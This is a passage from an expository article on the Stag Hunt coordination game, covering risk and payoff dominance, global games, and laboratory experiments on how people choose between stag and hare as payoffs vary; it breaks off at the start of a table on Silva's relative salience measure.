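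Imitation doesn't always favour stag, though. According to Weidenholzer, players in Kandori and colleagues' original model were imitating, since they switched to whichever action was earning more on average. Hare still prevailed, because everyone met everyone and two stag hunters could not get a good average by meeting only each other. However, *Individual and Cultural Learning in Stag Hunt* finds that cultural learning leads to cooperation more often than individual learning from beliefs does, across a class of generalised stag hunts.

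### Mistakes that change the answer

The count of two against eight also assumes that every mistake is equally likely. James Bergin and Barton Lipman showed that the prediction depends on how likely each mistake is assumed to be, and Weidenholzer lists this dependence among the main drawbacks of the approach. Suppose that hare hunters make mistakes with probability ε, but stag hunters make them with probability ε⁵. Two mistakes by stag hunters then have a probability of about ε¹⁰, and eight mistakes by hare hunters about ε⁸. Leaving stag is now the rarer event, so stag prevails, even though the payoffs have not changed.

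Another drawback, which Weidenholzer credits to Kim and Wong, is that adding an action nobody should ever choose can change the outcome. Suppose the ten hunters can also blow a horn. Blowing it always pays −1, but it drives so much game toward a stag hunter that hunting stag with a horn-blower pays 10,000. If everybody hunts hare and one person blows the horn by mistake, hunting stag would pay each of the others 1111 on average, while hunting hare still pays 800. They may all switch before the horn-blower stops, so a single mistake can now take the group from hare to stag, while going back still takes two mistakes.

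In these models, a population ends up hunting hare if its players make best replies, stay where they are and are equally prone to every mistake. The models don't establish that every population that learns by trial and error will do the same. Weidenholzer notes that local interaction makes the result less sensitive to the kind of mistake players make and to useless extra actions, if the population is large enough.

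### A cutoff from private doubt

Rational players who make no mistakes can also end up at the risk-dominant equilibrium if they are slightly unsure about the payoffs. In a global game, the payoffs come from a game picked at random from a range of possible games, and each player sees them with a small private error. Carlsson and van Damme (1993) introduced the idea in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*.

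As before, a hunter gets 1000 from a shared stag and nothing from hunting stag alone, but a hare is now worth x, whatever the partner does. All values of x from −200 to 1200 are equally likely. (A negative value means that catching a hare leaves the hunter worse off than catching nothing.) Each hunter gets an estimate of x that is off by at most 10 in either direction, with all errors in that range equally likely and independent of the partner's error. The hunters know all this about each other, but neither sees the other's estimate.

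A hunter who estimates the hare's value at below 0 should hunt stag whatever the partner does, because the hare is worth less than 0 on average and hunting stag yields at least 0. If a hunter's estimate is exactly 0, the partner's estimate is equally likely to be higher or lower, and a partner with a lower estimate will hunt stag. The partner therefore hunts stag with a probability of at least one half, so hunting stag yields at least 500 on average, compared with 0 for the hare.

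Since stag is better by a wide margin at 0, it is also better a little above 0. With errors of up to 10, this step rules out hare for estimates up to about 16. A partner with an estimate below 16 will therefore hunt stag, and the same argument extends the range to about 31, then to 45, and so on. At each boundary c, the hunter expects at least 500 from stag and c from hare, so the range keeps growing while c is below 500.

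The same reasoning works from the top down. Above 1000, a hunter should take the hare whatever the partner does. At exactly 1000, the partner has at least a 50% chance of hunting hare, so stag yields at most 500 on average and hare is better. The range where hare is better extends downward in this way until it also reaches 500.

The only rule that survives is to hunt stag when the estimate is below 500 and hare when it is above. For a known x, the belief threshold is x/1000, so hare becomes risk-dominant at x = 500. Payoff dominance would put the cutoff at 1000. Van Damme and Carlsson prove more generally that in two-by-two games, as the errors shrink to zero, eliminating dominated strategies step by step leaves only the risk-dominant choice.

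Such tiny errors can matter because they prevent common knowledge that the game is a Stag Hunt, even when both hunters know that it is. A hunter who estimates 800 knows that x is between 790 and 810, and so knows that joint stag would be better for both. But the partner's estimate could be as high as 820. A partner with that estimate would have to allow for the possibility that the hunter's is 840, and a hunter with 840 would have to consider a partner with 860. After ten such steps the chain reaches 1000, beyond which hare is the only sensible choice.

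This also gives a better reason to treat the partner as tossing a coin, as the usual test of risk dominance does. Gold and Colman object that a rational partner doesn't choose at random. In the global game, the partner follows a definite rule that the hunter knows. But a hunter whose own estimate is right at the cutoff can't tell which side of it the partner's estimate is on, and so considers the partner equally likely to choose either action.

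Morris and Shin (2000) describe the same pattern in larger groups. When the errors are very small, a player's choice follows from "diffuse" beliefs about how the others will act. If three hunters must all take part, the other two will join a hunter whose estimate is at the cutoff only if both of their estimates are lower. Each of the three is equally likely to have the highest estimate, so the chance that both join is one third, and the cutoff falls from 500 to about 333.

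### Where the argument stops

The derivation needs some possible values of x at which stag is best whatever the partner does, and others at which hare is, even if the actual value is far from both. If both hunters know that x is between 600 and 900, the elimination cannot start. The doubt must also be private. If both hunters see the same estimate and know that they do, joint stag and joint hare are both equilibria again for any estimate between 0 and 1000.

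*Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities* extends the result to games with any number of players and actions, provided that players gain more from a higher action when others choose higher ones. A single strategy for each player still survives as the errors vanish, but which strategy survives may depend on fine details of how the errors are distributed.

In *Inertial Coordination Games* (Koh, Li and Uzui, 2024), players learn privately about a lasting feature of their situation, and past play also affects their payoffs. They settle on the risk-dominant action in the long run only if they learn slowly enough, meaning that the precision of their estimates grows more slowly than the square of time. Getting one new, equally informative signal per round is slow enough, because precision then grows in proportion to time. If precision grows faster than the square of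 time, the players' initial play affects where they end up.

### What people do when the payoffs keep changing

Frederick Rankin, John Van Huyck and Raymond Battalio published an experiment in 2000 that looks a lot like a global game, except that the players knew the payoffs exactly. Groups of eight people played 75 stag hunts in changing pairs. Hunting stag paid 370 if both players did it and nothing if only one did. Hunting hare paid y, a number from 1 to 369 drawn each round, and was risk-dominant whenever y was above 185. The experimenters also added a random amount from 1 to 50 to every payoff in a round and shuffled which row and column stood for which action. This made it hard for players to repeat what had worked last time without thinking about the game.

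When Cooper and Van Huyck (2017) repeated the experiment with 12 new groups in *Coordination and Transfer*, joint stag was the only convention any group settled on. They counted a convention as settled if it fitted at least 80% of a group's choices in the last 15 rounds. Eight groups met this threshold for stag and a ninth just missed it. None settled on choosing the risk-dominant action or on always choosing hare. In four groups, every choice in those rounds was stag, although hare was risk-dominant in eight of the 15 games.

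However, between 75% and 93% of these groups' choices were already stag in the first 15 rounds. If a partner hunts stag 85% of the time, stag is the better reply for any y up to 314. Players who responded to what they saw would therefore have had little reason to leave stag in most rounds. This is the role of history that Ellison describes. 75 rounds are too few to tell what would happen in the very long run.

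Global games theory predicts that play in this design should move to risk dominance if each player gets a private estimate instead of the exact value. *When less information is good enough* (Van Huyck, Viriyavipart and Brown, 2018) tested this prediction. Hunting stag together paid 500 and hunting it alone paid 100, while the value of a hare changed in each of 100 rounds and was sometimes below 100 or above 500. In one treatment, information about the hare's value was public, and in the other, each player got a private estimate. Everyone played against all seven others in their group and received the average payoff. After each round, they learned the true value of the hare and how many people had chosen each action.

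Risk dominance puts the cutoff at 300, and payoff dominance puts it at 500. Play approached payoff dominance in both treatments and differed little between them. Individual cutoffs ranged from 289 to 511 with private estimates and from 344 to 504 with public information. The lowest, 289, was close to the 300 that the theory predicts for everyone. The most common exact rule was to hunt stag whenever a hare was worth less than 500.

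This is strong evidence against using the theorem to predict what people will do in such a game. It doesn't refute the theorem, which is about players who can carry out a long chain of eliminations and trust each other to do the same. Players also have little incentive to learn the answer from experience. In the example with errors of up to 10, if everybody else hunts stag for estimates below 900, the best reply is to use a cutoff of about 889. The two rules differ only for estimates between 889 and 900, which come up in fewer than 1% of hunts. A player could go a long time without noticing the advantage of being slightly more cautious, and the cutoff would have to fall by many such steps to reach 500.

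The experiment also doesn't rule out the models with rare mistakes, because those models make predictions about the very long run. The groups' results seem to depend more on where they started. In the groups that ended with lower cutoffs, many players had begun with low ones, and the rest lowered theirs once they saw that they couldn't coordinate on anything higher. In answers that players gave after the experiment, Van Huyck and colleagues saw signs that people had begun with wishful thinking rather than a principle for choosing an equilibrium.

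These results also don't make payoff dominance a general rule. Van Huyck and colleagues suspect that the high level of coordination was due more to peculiarities of their design than to the merits of payoff dominance. According to Cooper and Van Huyck, the standard view before the 2000 experiment was that people who play the same stag hunt repeatedly end up at the risk-dominant equilibrium.

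## What people choose as the payoffs change

The older view, that repeated play leads to risk dominance, draws heavily on one experiment. In *Communication in Coordination Games*, Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1992) used the Stag Hunt with payoffs of 1000, 800 and 0, in which stag's basin of attraction is 0.2. They mainly studied what happens when players can talk before choosing, but they also ran the game without talk for comparison. Each person played every other member of the group twice, and the experiment lasted 22 rounds.

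In *Coordination in stag hunt games* (Silva, 2024), 57% of people hunted stag in the first round, 27% a quarter of the way through, 7% at the halfway point and 3% in the last round. People who respond to experience would be expected to switch to hare, because when 57% of possible partners hunt stag, hunting stag pays 570 on average and hunting hare pays 800. Each person who switches lowers the average payoff from hunting stag for everyone else.

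Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, ran the same game with 40 people in Manchester, who played ten rounds and never met the same partner twice. Both partners hunted stag in only 2% of the hunts. In 30%, one partner hunted stag alone and got nothing. They also ran a version in which hare paid 900 against a stag hunter and 700 against another hare hunter, which lowers stag's basin of attraction to 0.125. Both partners hunted stag in 5.5% of those hunts, and people's choices in the last round did not differ significantly between the two games.

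### Why the early studies disagreed

These results come from games where stag has a small basin. In *Risk Dominance and Coordination Failures in Static Games*, Straub (1995) tested five payoff tables, with ten people playing each for nine rounds. One was Cooper and colleagues' game. In another, stag was risk-dominant with a basin of two thirds, and the share of players choosing stag rose from 90% in the first round to 100% in the eighth.

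The results from a third payoff table are harder to reconcile with the older view. Stag's basin was only one third, so hare was risk-dominant, but nine out of ten people hunted stag in both the first round and the eighth. Silva reports that stag averaged 48% in the last round across the four games in which it was not risk-dominant, but no single game was close to that average. With ten people per game, the spread Silva reports is possible only if nobody hunted stag in two of the games, nine people did in the third, and all ten did in the fourth.

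Straub concluded that people fail to coordinate on stag only when hare is risk-dominant, and that even then they don't always fail. The evidence is weak because only one group played each game. Ten people who keep meeting one another share a history, so a group that happens to start well counts as one success rather than ten.

Schmidt, Shupp and colleagues (2003), in *Playing safe in coordination games*, varied the payoffs more systematically and found that people chose the payoff-dominant action more often than not. In their sessions with changing partners, 160 people played one of four games for eight rounds. Silva's figures show stag rising slightly, from 61% to 66%. Dal Bó and colleagues point out that this conclusion contrasts sharply with that of Cooper and colleagues, who wrote that "coordination failures always occur".

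Much of the gap comes from the choice of games. Two of Schmidt and colleagues' four games had a basin of 0.5, where neither action is risk-dominant, and the other two had a basin of 0.25. All four are more favorable to stag than Cooper and colleagues' game, which had a basin of 0.2, and the two with a basin of 0.5 are much more so. An average over the four mixes very different results. In the pooled data of Dal Bó and colleagues, stag reached 90% by the eighth round in games with the same payoff proportions as the two with a basin of 0.5. In one of the games with a basin of 0.25, it fell from 47% to 20%.

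Schmidt and colleagues also reported that changes in risk dominance affected what people did, while changes in the level of payoff dominance did not. In *When and Why?*, a survey of coordination experiments, Devetag and Ortmann (2006) note that this conflicts with other studies, including one in which Clark and colleagues changed the riskiness of stag and saw no difference. That conflict may be smaller than it looks, because Clark and colleagues lowered the basin from 0.2 to 0.125 in a game where almost everyone was already giving up on stag, so stag choices had little room to fall further.

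Devetag and Ortmann's conclusion that coordination failure is probably the exception seems too optimistic for the two-person hunt, though it also covers games with larger groups and more actions. Silva collected 182 sessions from ten experiments, using only games in which stag was not risk-dominant. In 77% of the sessions, at least half of the players hunted stag in the first round. By the last round, at least half hunted hare in 71% of the sessions. But in 18% of the sessions, at least 80% of the players were still hunting stag at the end, which one would not expect from the older view.

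### Putting different games on one scale

Dal Bó and colleagues reanalyzed the raw data from eight papers, including those by Cooper and colleagues, Straub, and Schmidt and colleagues. They kept only two-player, two-action games in which players could not communicate and did not stay with one partner. The resulting data covered 18 treatments, each with a different payoff table, and included 90 sessions and 970 people. They compared the first round with the eighth, the last round that every experiment reached.

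The experiments used different payoffs, so Dal Bó and colleagues needed a common scale. They measured both deviation losses in units of what the players gain by moving together from joint hare to joint stag:

Λ = (R − T) / (R − P)

λ = (P − S) / (R − P)

Λ (capital lambda) is what a player loses by switching from stag to hare while the other player stays with stag, and λ (small lambda) is what a player loses by switching from hare to stag while the other stays with hare. The basin of stag is Λ/(Λ + λ). In Cooper and colleagues' game, the joint gain is 200, and in units of that gain, Λ is 1 and λ is 4.

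As one would expect, people hunted stag more when the loss Λ was larger and less when the loss λ was larger. Both effects grew with experience. In the eighth round, nearly everyone hunted stag in the two treatments where it was risk-dominant (96% and 100%). In the other treatments, the rate ranged from 0% to 90%, and it reached 100% in some individual sessions.

In the eighth round, the size of stag's basin of attraction predicts choices better than which action is risk-dominant. In a statistical model that includes both, a basin larger by 0.1 is associated with about 18 percentage points more stag choices, and risk dominance has no reliable additional effect. In the first round, risk dominance has a clear effect of its own, but basin size does not. People seem to respond to the finer differences between games only after playing for a while.

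Still, games with the same basin can produce very different results. The pooled data include five pairs of Λ and λ for which the basin is 0.2:

| Λ | λ | Stag in round 1 | Stag in round 8 | Lowest and highest session in round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.091 | 0.364 | 75% | 71% | 38% and 100% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 70% | 55% | 13% and 88% |
| 0.375 | 1.5 | 72% | 55% | 25% and 100% |
| 1 | 4 | 41% | 13% | 0% and 50% |
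| 2 | 8 | 53% | 31% | 0% and 75% |

The basin depends only on the ratio of the two losses, not on their size relative to the joint gain. Both losses are tiny relative to that gain in the top row and large in the bottom row. Stag is most common in the top row, which suggests that relative size matters too, and other payoff measures are meant to account for it.

The experiments also differed in how often the same players met. The row where people chose stag least often, with Λ at 1, comes from experiments by Cooper and colleagues, Straub, and Clark and colleagues, in which players met the same person at most twice. In the other four rows, groups of eight played 75 rounds, so each pair could expect to meet about 11 times. Dal Bó and colleagues think these repeated meetings explain part of the variation, because someone who expects to meet a partner again has a reason to risk choosing stag early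 on.

Another weakness of pooling is that the basin lay between one fifth and one third in 72% of the treatments. Data bunched like this can't show much about what happens as the basin grows, so Dal Bó and colleagues ran their own experiment.

### Sixteen hunts at once

Their new design gave each person 16 stag hunts on one screen. In every game, each player earned 90 points if both hunted stag and 60 if both hunted hare. The games covered every combination of four payoffs for hunting hare against a stag hunter (T = 25, 45, 65 or 85) and four for hunting stag alone (S = 10, 20, 30 or 40). Stag was risk-dominant in half of the games, and its basin of attraction ranged from 0.091 to 0.765.

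In the main treatment, 70 students at Brown University made all 16 choices in each of 15 rounds. Each player kept the same partner for all 16 games of a round, and no two players were paired in more than one round. The instructions called the actions "1" and "2" rather than stag and hare. At the end, the experimenters picked one game from one round and paid 35 cents a point for it, plus $10 for taking part.

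Take the game with T = 65 and S = 20:

| | Partner plays stag | Partner plays hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Player plays stag** | 90 | 20 |
| **Player plays hare** | 65 | 60 |

A player who switches from joint stag to hare loses 25 points, and one who switches from joint hare to stag loses 40. Joint stag gives each player 30 points more than joint hare. So Λ is 25/30, or 5/6, and λ is 40/30, or 4/3. The basin is 25/(25 + 40), or 0.385, and stag is worth hunting only if the probability that the partner joins is at least 0.615. Against a partner who is equally likely to hunt stag or hare, stag averages 55 points and hare 62.5, so hare is risk-dominant. In dollars, joint stag pays each player $31.50, joint hare pays $21 and hunting stag alone pays $7.

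In the first round, 47% of the players hunted stag in this game. Against partners like that, stag averaged about 53 points and hare about 62. By the last round, only 20% were still hunting stag. The full results, in order of basin size, are:

| Basin of stag | T | S | Stag in round 1 | Stag in round 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.091 | 85 | 10 | 40% | 9% |
| 0.111 | 85 | 20 | 39% | 11% |
| 0.143 | 85 | 30 | 51% | 21% |
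| 0.200 | 85 | 40 | 60% | 50% |
| 0.333 | 65 | 10 | 44% | 10% |
| 0.385 | 65 | 20 | 47% | 20% |
| 0.455 | 65 | 30 | 56% | 36% |
| 0.474 | 45 | 10 | 43% | 19% |
| 0.529 | 45 | 20 | 59% | 40% |
| 0.556 | 65 | 40 | 73% | 84% |
| 0.565 | 25 | 10 | 63% | 57% |
| 0.600 | 45 | 30 | 74% | 80% |
| 0.619 | 25 | 20 | 73% | 91% |
| 0.684 | 25 | 30 | 81% | 96% |
| 0.692 | 45 | 40 | 84% | 96% |
| 0.765 | 25 | 40 | 84% | 97% |

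Payoff dominance does not reliably predict what people choose. It selects stag in every row, but a majority hunted stag in only seven of the 16 games in the last round, down from 11 in the first.

Risk dominance predicts choices better. In the eight games where hare is risk-dominant, the share of stag choices fell from 48% to 22% on average. In the eight where stag is risk-dominant, it rose from 74% to 80%. By the last round, the majority choice matched the risk-dominant action in 14 of the 16 games, with one tie and one miss. Dal Bó and colleagues nonetheless reject risk dominance as a way to predict which equilibrium people will reach, with good reason, because a bare majority falls well short of an equilibrium, in which everyone makes the same choice.

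A simple account of learning explains most of the changes between the first and last rounds. If the share of people hunting stag at the start is above the belief threshold, stag earns more than hare and should spread; if it is below, stag should decline. In the game with T = 45 and S = 30, the threshold is 0.4 and 74% began with stag, so stag hunters averaged about 75 points against 49 for hare hunters, and the stag rate rose to 80%. The average stag rate moved in the predicted direction in 13 of the 16 games. In the other three, with basins of 0.455, 0.529 and 0.565, stag earned more at first, but people still shifted toward hare, the safer choice.

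This also explains why payoffs matter more with experience. The opening rates in the table range only from 39% to 84%, because people who haven't yet played have just a rough idea of what others will do. But if 60% choose stag at first, stag then becomes less common in a game where it is the better choice only if at least 80% choose it, and more common in a game where 40% is enough.

### Where risk dominance gives the wrong answer

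With T = 45 and S = 20, stag is narrowly risk-dominant, with a basin of 0.529, but only 40% of the players hunted stag in the last round. With T = 85 and S = 40, hare is risk-dominant by a wide margin, since the basin of stag is 0.2, but half of the players hunted stag. Based on either risk dominance or basin size, more players should have hunted stag in the first game than in the second.

Part of the reason may be how much a player loses by hunting stag alone. When the partner hunts hare, hunting stag earns 20 points less than hunting hare in the game with a basin of 0.2, and 40 points less in the game with a basin of 0.529. Three games with almost equal basins show a similar pattern. At basins of 0.529, 0.556 and 0.565, the final rates were 40%, 84% and 57%, and the 84% came from the game in which a lone stag hunter still gets 40 points. This comparison is only suggestive, because each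 average comes from just four sessions.

Sessions with identical payoffs could turn out very differently. With T = 25 and S = 10, stag is risk-dominant with a basin of 0.565. More than 90% of the players came to hunt stag in one session and fewer than 20% did in another, though the instructions, payments and university were the same. The average of 57% for this game is a poor guide to what any particular group will do. Both groups may have been responding sensibly to the people around them, since stag is the better choice only if more than 43.5% of the others hunt it.

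How well the basin predicted choices also depended on which action was risk-dominant. In Dal Bó and colleagues' model of the last round, enlarging the basin by 0.1 adds about 40 percentage points to the rate of stag when stag is risk-dominant, but only about two when hare is, which is too little to distinguish from zero. The 40-point increase can't apply everywhere, since no rate can exceed 100%. An earlier review by Dal Bó and Fréchette found the same pattern in repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas, which can have the structure of a stag hunt. Cooperation is low and fairly flat until it becomes risk-dominant, and then it rises.

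### Paying with chances of a prize

The basins in the table are exact only if players care just about average earnings. Risk aversion might therefore explain why so many people avoided stag even when it was narrowly risk-dominant.

Dal Bó and colleagues tested this with a payment method that Alvin Roth and Michael Malouf introduced in 1979. Another 70 students played the same 16 games, but their points were percentage chances of winning a single $35 prize. A player who earned 90 points had a 90% chance of winning the prize and otherwise got nothing.

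The method works because there are only two possible results, the prize and no prize. A 60% chance of the prize is worth 60% as much as the prize itself, however much the player values $35. Someone who dislikes gambles can't avoid them by choosing hare, because hare also gives only a chance of the prize. Players can do better only by getting more points on average. In the game with T = 65 and S = 20, the belief threshold is therefore 0.615 for every player who values each extra percentage point of chance equally. The average payment for any result is the same as before. For example, 90 points are still worth $31.50 on average.

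The change in payment made almost no difference. The rates of stag differed significantly in three of the 16 games in the first round and in none in the last. The estimated effect of the lottery in the combined last-round data is zero, but with only eight sessions, this estimate is imprecise. Its standard error is about 12 percentage points, so a real effect of 20 points in either direction is still plausible. The standard error for the first round is about five points, which makes a large effect there much less plausible.

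The older experiments by Cooper and colleagues, Straub, and Duffy and Feltovich, whose data are also in the pool, support the same conclusion. They all paid with lottery chances, and their results don't differ consistently from those of the experiments that paid in money. Stag choices collapsed in Cooper and colleagues' game even though the payment method was meant to make a dislike of gambles irrelevant. Players were still unsure what their partners would do, because no payment method can reveal that. Comparing group averages can't show whether more cautious individuals choose hare more often.

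### The same game on its own

Showing 16 games on one screen produced a lot of data, but people don't face 16 stag hunts at once outside a laboratory. To test whether this format affected people's choices, Dal Bó and colleagues picked two of the 16 games and had new groups play the same single game in every round. Sixty-six people played the game with T = 45 and S = 30, and 68 played the one with T = 65 and S = 20.

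Both groups hunted stag more than the people who had played the same game among 15 others. For T = 45 and S = 30, where stag is risk-dominant, the difference was unclear at first but became large and lasted to the end. For T = 65 and S = 20, the difference appeared in the first round. Stag fell to 20% in this game among people who played all 16, but among those who played only this game, it became more common with experience and reached high rates, even though hare is risk-dominant. Silva finds the same difference between playing one game and playing several in the larger collection of experiments.

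This is a serious problem for predicting play from the payoff table. The payoffs, the number of rounds and the rule that partners never meet twice were all the same, yet stag spread or died out depending on the setting. People in the older studies also played one game at a time, which helps explain why the pooled data show more stag than the 16-game experiment does at mid-sized basins.

One possible reason is that sixteen games take more thought than one, and people under mental strain may choose the safer action. Dal Bó and colleagues tried to test this by making the single games more complicated. They added three actions between hare and stag, which gave each game five equilibria in which nobody randomises. Players who chose the same action got 60 points for hare, 68, 75 or 83 for the actions in between, and 90 for stag. The payoffs for combinations of hare and stag stayed the same, so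 a player who chose stag against hare still got 30 points in one game and 20 in the other.

Only a minority of players used the extra actions, and among the others the split between stag and hare changed over time much as it had in the single games with two actions. So having more actions and equilibria does not by itself push people towards hare. But keeping track of 16 games takes a different kind of effort from thinking about five actions in one game, and this test doesn't show whether that effort pushes people towards hare.

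The other games on the screen may also have influenced people directly. Dal Bó and colleagues compared each game with the ones directly above, below and to either side of it in the grid. In the first round, stag was about 2.5 percentage points more common when these neighbours' average basin was larger by 0.1, after allowing for the game's own basin. By the last round, the estimate was too imprecise to tell whether the effect had lasted. Someone who settles on hare in several risky games may carry the habit over to the next one. But neighbouring games also had similar payoffs, so part of the effect could come from features of the game itself that its basin doesn't capture. A cleaner test would keep one game fixed and change the others around it.

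### What the basin predicts

The basin is most useful for comparing games that people play under the same conditions. In the 16-game experiment, the rate of stag rises from 9% with a small basin to 97% with a large one. The pattern also appears in the pooled studies and with lottery payments, so it doesn't depend on one method. But a basin of 0.385 doesn't correspond to a particular rate of stag, because the rate also depends on whether people play only that game or other games too, and on what the group happens to choose at first.

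According to Silva, the 2021 published version of Dal Bó and colleagues' paper finds that most people follow something like a cutoff rule, hunting stag when its basin is above a certain size and hare when it is below. If people have different cutoffs, the group's rate of stag will rise gradually with the basin even though each person switches abruptly. Silva argues that the cutoff applies not to basin size but to another property of the payoffs, which also reflects how much more joint stag pays than joint hare.

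We can't tell from the 16 games whether that reward matters, because joint stag was worth 90 points and joint hare 60 in all of them. Only the losses from a mismatch varied. An experiment has to vary both these losses and stag's payoff advantage to separate the two criteria. Jagau (2024) set out to do this in *To Catch a Stag* and found that payoff dominance and risk dominance independently affect people's choices. This conflicts with Schmidt and colleagues' finding that the level of payoff dominance makes no significant difference, and it means that a measure built only from the two deviation losses misses the effect of payoff dominance.

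## Payoff measures that predict more than risk dominance does

The basin does not measure how large the two deviation losses are. Raymond Battalio, Larry Samuelson and John Van Huyck tested whether their size matters in an experiment published in 2001. They used three stag hunts in which a shared stag paid 45 points and hunting stag alone paid nothing.

| Hare against a stag hunter (T) | Joint hare (P) | R − T | P − S | Sum of the two losses |
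|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 40 | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| 40 | 20 | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| 42 | 12 | 3 | 12 | 15 |

Stag has a basin of 0.2 in every row, so people should play the three games alike if only the basin matters. Eight groups of eight played each game for 75 rounds, with partners changing at random, and another team later ran the bottom game again. In the pooled data of Dal Bó and colleagues, by the eighth round people chose stag least often in the top game and most often in the bottom one. The share choosing stag continued to fall after that. Silva puts the average over Battalio and colleagues' three games at 62.5% in the first round and 24% in the last.

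### What a wrong choice costs

Battalio and colleagues explained the differences with the last column of the table, which they called the optimisation premium:

premium = (R − T) + (P − S)

If the partner plays stag with probability p, the average payoff from stag minus the average payoff from hare is

p(R − T) − (1 − p)(P − S) = premium × (p − belief threshold).

The threshold determines which action is better, and the premium determines how much better it is. The threshold is 0.8 in all three games, so hare is better when 60% of possible partners hunt stag. A player who hunts stag anyway gives up 10 points a round in the top game, 5 in the middle one and 3 in the bottom one. When the premium is small, people have less to gain by switching to hare and may take longer to notice that it is better.

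A large premium can favour stag as well as hare. If 90% of a group hunted stag, stag would earn 5 points more than hare in the top game and only 1.5 more in the bottom one, so the large premium would help keep the group at stag. It favoured hare in this experiment because groups typically started well below 80%.

But the advantage of joint stag over joint hare also grows from 5 points in the top game to 33 in the bottom one. People may have stayed with stag longer because mistakes lost them fewer points or because joint stag offered a larger gain, and these three games can't separate the two explanations.

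### How much each action leaves to the partner

Dimitri Dubois and colleagues proposed another measure in 2012, relative riskiness. It divides the range of payoffs a hare hunter might get by the range a stag hunter might get:

relative riskiness = |T − P| / (R − S)

When relative riskiness is zero, hare pays the same whatever the partner does, as in the hunt with payoffs of 1000, 800 and 0. When it is near one, hare is almost as risky as stag, so safety is a weaker reason to play it. In Battalio and colleagues' games, relative riskiness rises from 0.11 (5/45) to 0.44 (20/45) and then 0.67 (30/45) while the premium falls, so it could explain their results too.

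Dubois and colleagues tried to separate the effects of relative riskiness and the premium with three games, again with a basin of 0.2 and 75 rounds. One had payoffs proportional to those of the bottom game in the table. The other two had a relative riskiness of only 0.25 and differed in their premium. Lowering relative riskiness while the premium stayed the same made stag much less common. Raising the premium while relative riskiness stayed the same did not change how often people hunted stag, but it made them respond more strongly to what had happened before.

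This is evidence against the premium as a predictor of which action people choose. It is weaker evidence for relative riskiness, because a third quantity, the advantage of joint stag over joint hare, changed again. With the premium and the basin both fixed, lowering the ratio from 0.67 to 0.25 also shrinks this advantage to about a quarter of its size. In both experiments, people hunted stag more when the advantage was larger.

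### Two hunts that tie on everything so far

*Decomposing coordination failure in stag hunt games* (Kendall, 2018) is the public plan for an experiment published in 2022. Kendall set out to build two games that have the same values on the existing measures. The table gives each payoff in points, minus what a lone stag hunter gets. Subtracting the same number from every payoff changes none of the measures.

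| | Game 1 | Game 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared stag | 14 | 84 |
| Hare against a stag hunter | 3 | 73 |
| Joint hare | 13 | 13 |
| Stag alone | 0 | 0 |
| Basin of stag | 11/24 = 0.46 | 11/24 = 0.46 |
| Optimisation premium | 11 + 13 = 24 | 11 + 13 = 24 |
| Relative riskiness | 10/14 = 0.71 | 60/84 = 0.71 |
| Advantage of joint stag over joint hare | 1 | 71 |
| Stag in round 1 | 64% | 81% |
| Stag in round 75 | 50% | 88% |

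Hare is narrowly risk-dominant in both games. A player who cares only about their own average points and holds the same belief about the partner in both games has equal reason to hunt stag in each. Yet Silva reports a gap between the games of 17 percentage points in the first round and 38 in the last.

The initial gap between the games may explain much of the later gap. The belief threshold is 0.54 in both games, so on average groups started only a little above it in Game 1 and far above it in Game 2. Kendall planned for groups of eight, with partners changing at random within the group. If each of eight people independently hunts stag with a probability of 64%, as in Game 1, about 32% of groups will start with four or fewer stag hunters, which is below the threshold. With Game 2's probability of 81%, only about 5% of groups will.

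The results of individual sessions are consistent with this. By the end, everyone hunted stag in one of the four Game 1 sessions, almost everyone hunted hare in another, and choices in the remaining two were split about evenly. Each session had 16 people, so an even split could mean that one group of eight had settled on stag and the other on hare. The 50% is a rough figure because there were so few groups.

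### The part of the payoff that players can't influence

Kendall built the two games by splitting every payoff into three parts. The kernel is the average of the four payoffs. The strategic part consists of half of each deviation loss, here 5.5 and 6.5. The behavioural value, b, captures how much better a player does when the partner hunts stag, whatever the player does:

b = [(R + T) − (P + S)] / 4

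In Game 2, the kernel is 42.5 and b is 36. The four payoffs are then:

- shared stag: 42.5 + 36 + 5.5 = 84
- hare against a stag hunter: 42.5 + 36 − 5.5 = 73
- joint hare: 42.5 − 36 + 6.5 = 13
- stag alone: 42.5 − 36 − 6.5 = 0

In Game 1, the strategic part is the same, but the kernel is 7.5 and b is only 1. The two games therefore differ only in payoffs that a player's own choice does not affect, such as the 500-point bonus that a hunter gets whenever the partner hunts hare. Such payoffs are irrelevant under best-reply invariance, one of the axioms behind risk dominance. Kendall's result suggests that the axiom does not describe how people behave, although it could still describe how a rational player should behave.

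Generosity is another possible explanation. In Game 2, a player who hunts stag when the partner hunts hare gives up 13 points and raises the partner's payoff by 60. Anyone who values a point for the partner at more than about 22% of a point for themselves would prefer stag whatever the partner does, so for them Game 2 is no longer a Stag Hunt. In Game 1, hunting stag when the partner hunts hare also gives up 13 points, but it lowers the partner's payoff by 10.

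Silva doubts that the behavioural value is what matters, and suspects that people respond to the difference between the two equilibrium payoffs, R − P. Kendall's pair can't settle this, because the two quantities are tied together:

R − P = 2b + [(R − T) − (P − S)] / 2

If the deviation losses are fixed, raising b by one raises R − P by two, so their effects cannot be separated. Silva therefore used a larger set of games with different losses, in which R − P predicted choices and b did not. This supports Silva, but the comparison is a little uneven. The second term in the equation compares the deviation losses, as risk dominance does, so R − P contains some information about risk that b lacks.

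Kendall's follow-up with 40 Stag Hunts and no feedback also suggests that b doesn't matter in every game. The games came in ten sets of four, with only b changing within a set. Choices differed clearly within the five sets with belief thresholds of at least 0.63, but not within the other five, which had thresholds of 0.59 or lower.

### Relative salience

Silva's own measure combines the reward from joint stag with the risk of hunting it. The first step is to rescale the payoffs so that hunting stag alone is worth 0 and a shared stag is worth 1. On this scale, α is the payoff from joint hare and β is the payoff from hare against a stag hunter. Silva then calculates two shares:

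salience of stag's payoff = e / (e + e^α)

salience of hare's risk = e^α / (e^α + e^(1 − β))

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. Models of consumer choice often use formulas like these to turn a difference in value into the share of people who would pick an option, assuming that people also have private tastes the researcher cannot see. The first formula compares the two equilibrium payoffs, as payoff dominance does. The second compares the two deviation losses, as risk dominance does, since α is also the rescaled P − S and 1 − β is the rescaled R − T. Relative salience is the first share divided by the second, and a value above 1 favours stag.

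| | α | β | Salience of stag's payoff | Salience of hare's risk | Relative salience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
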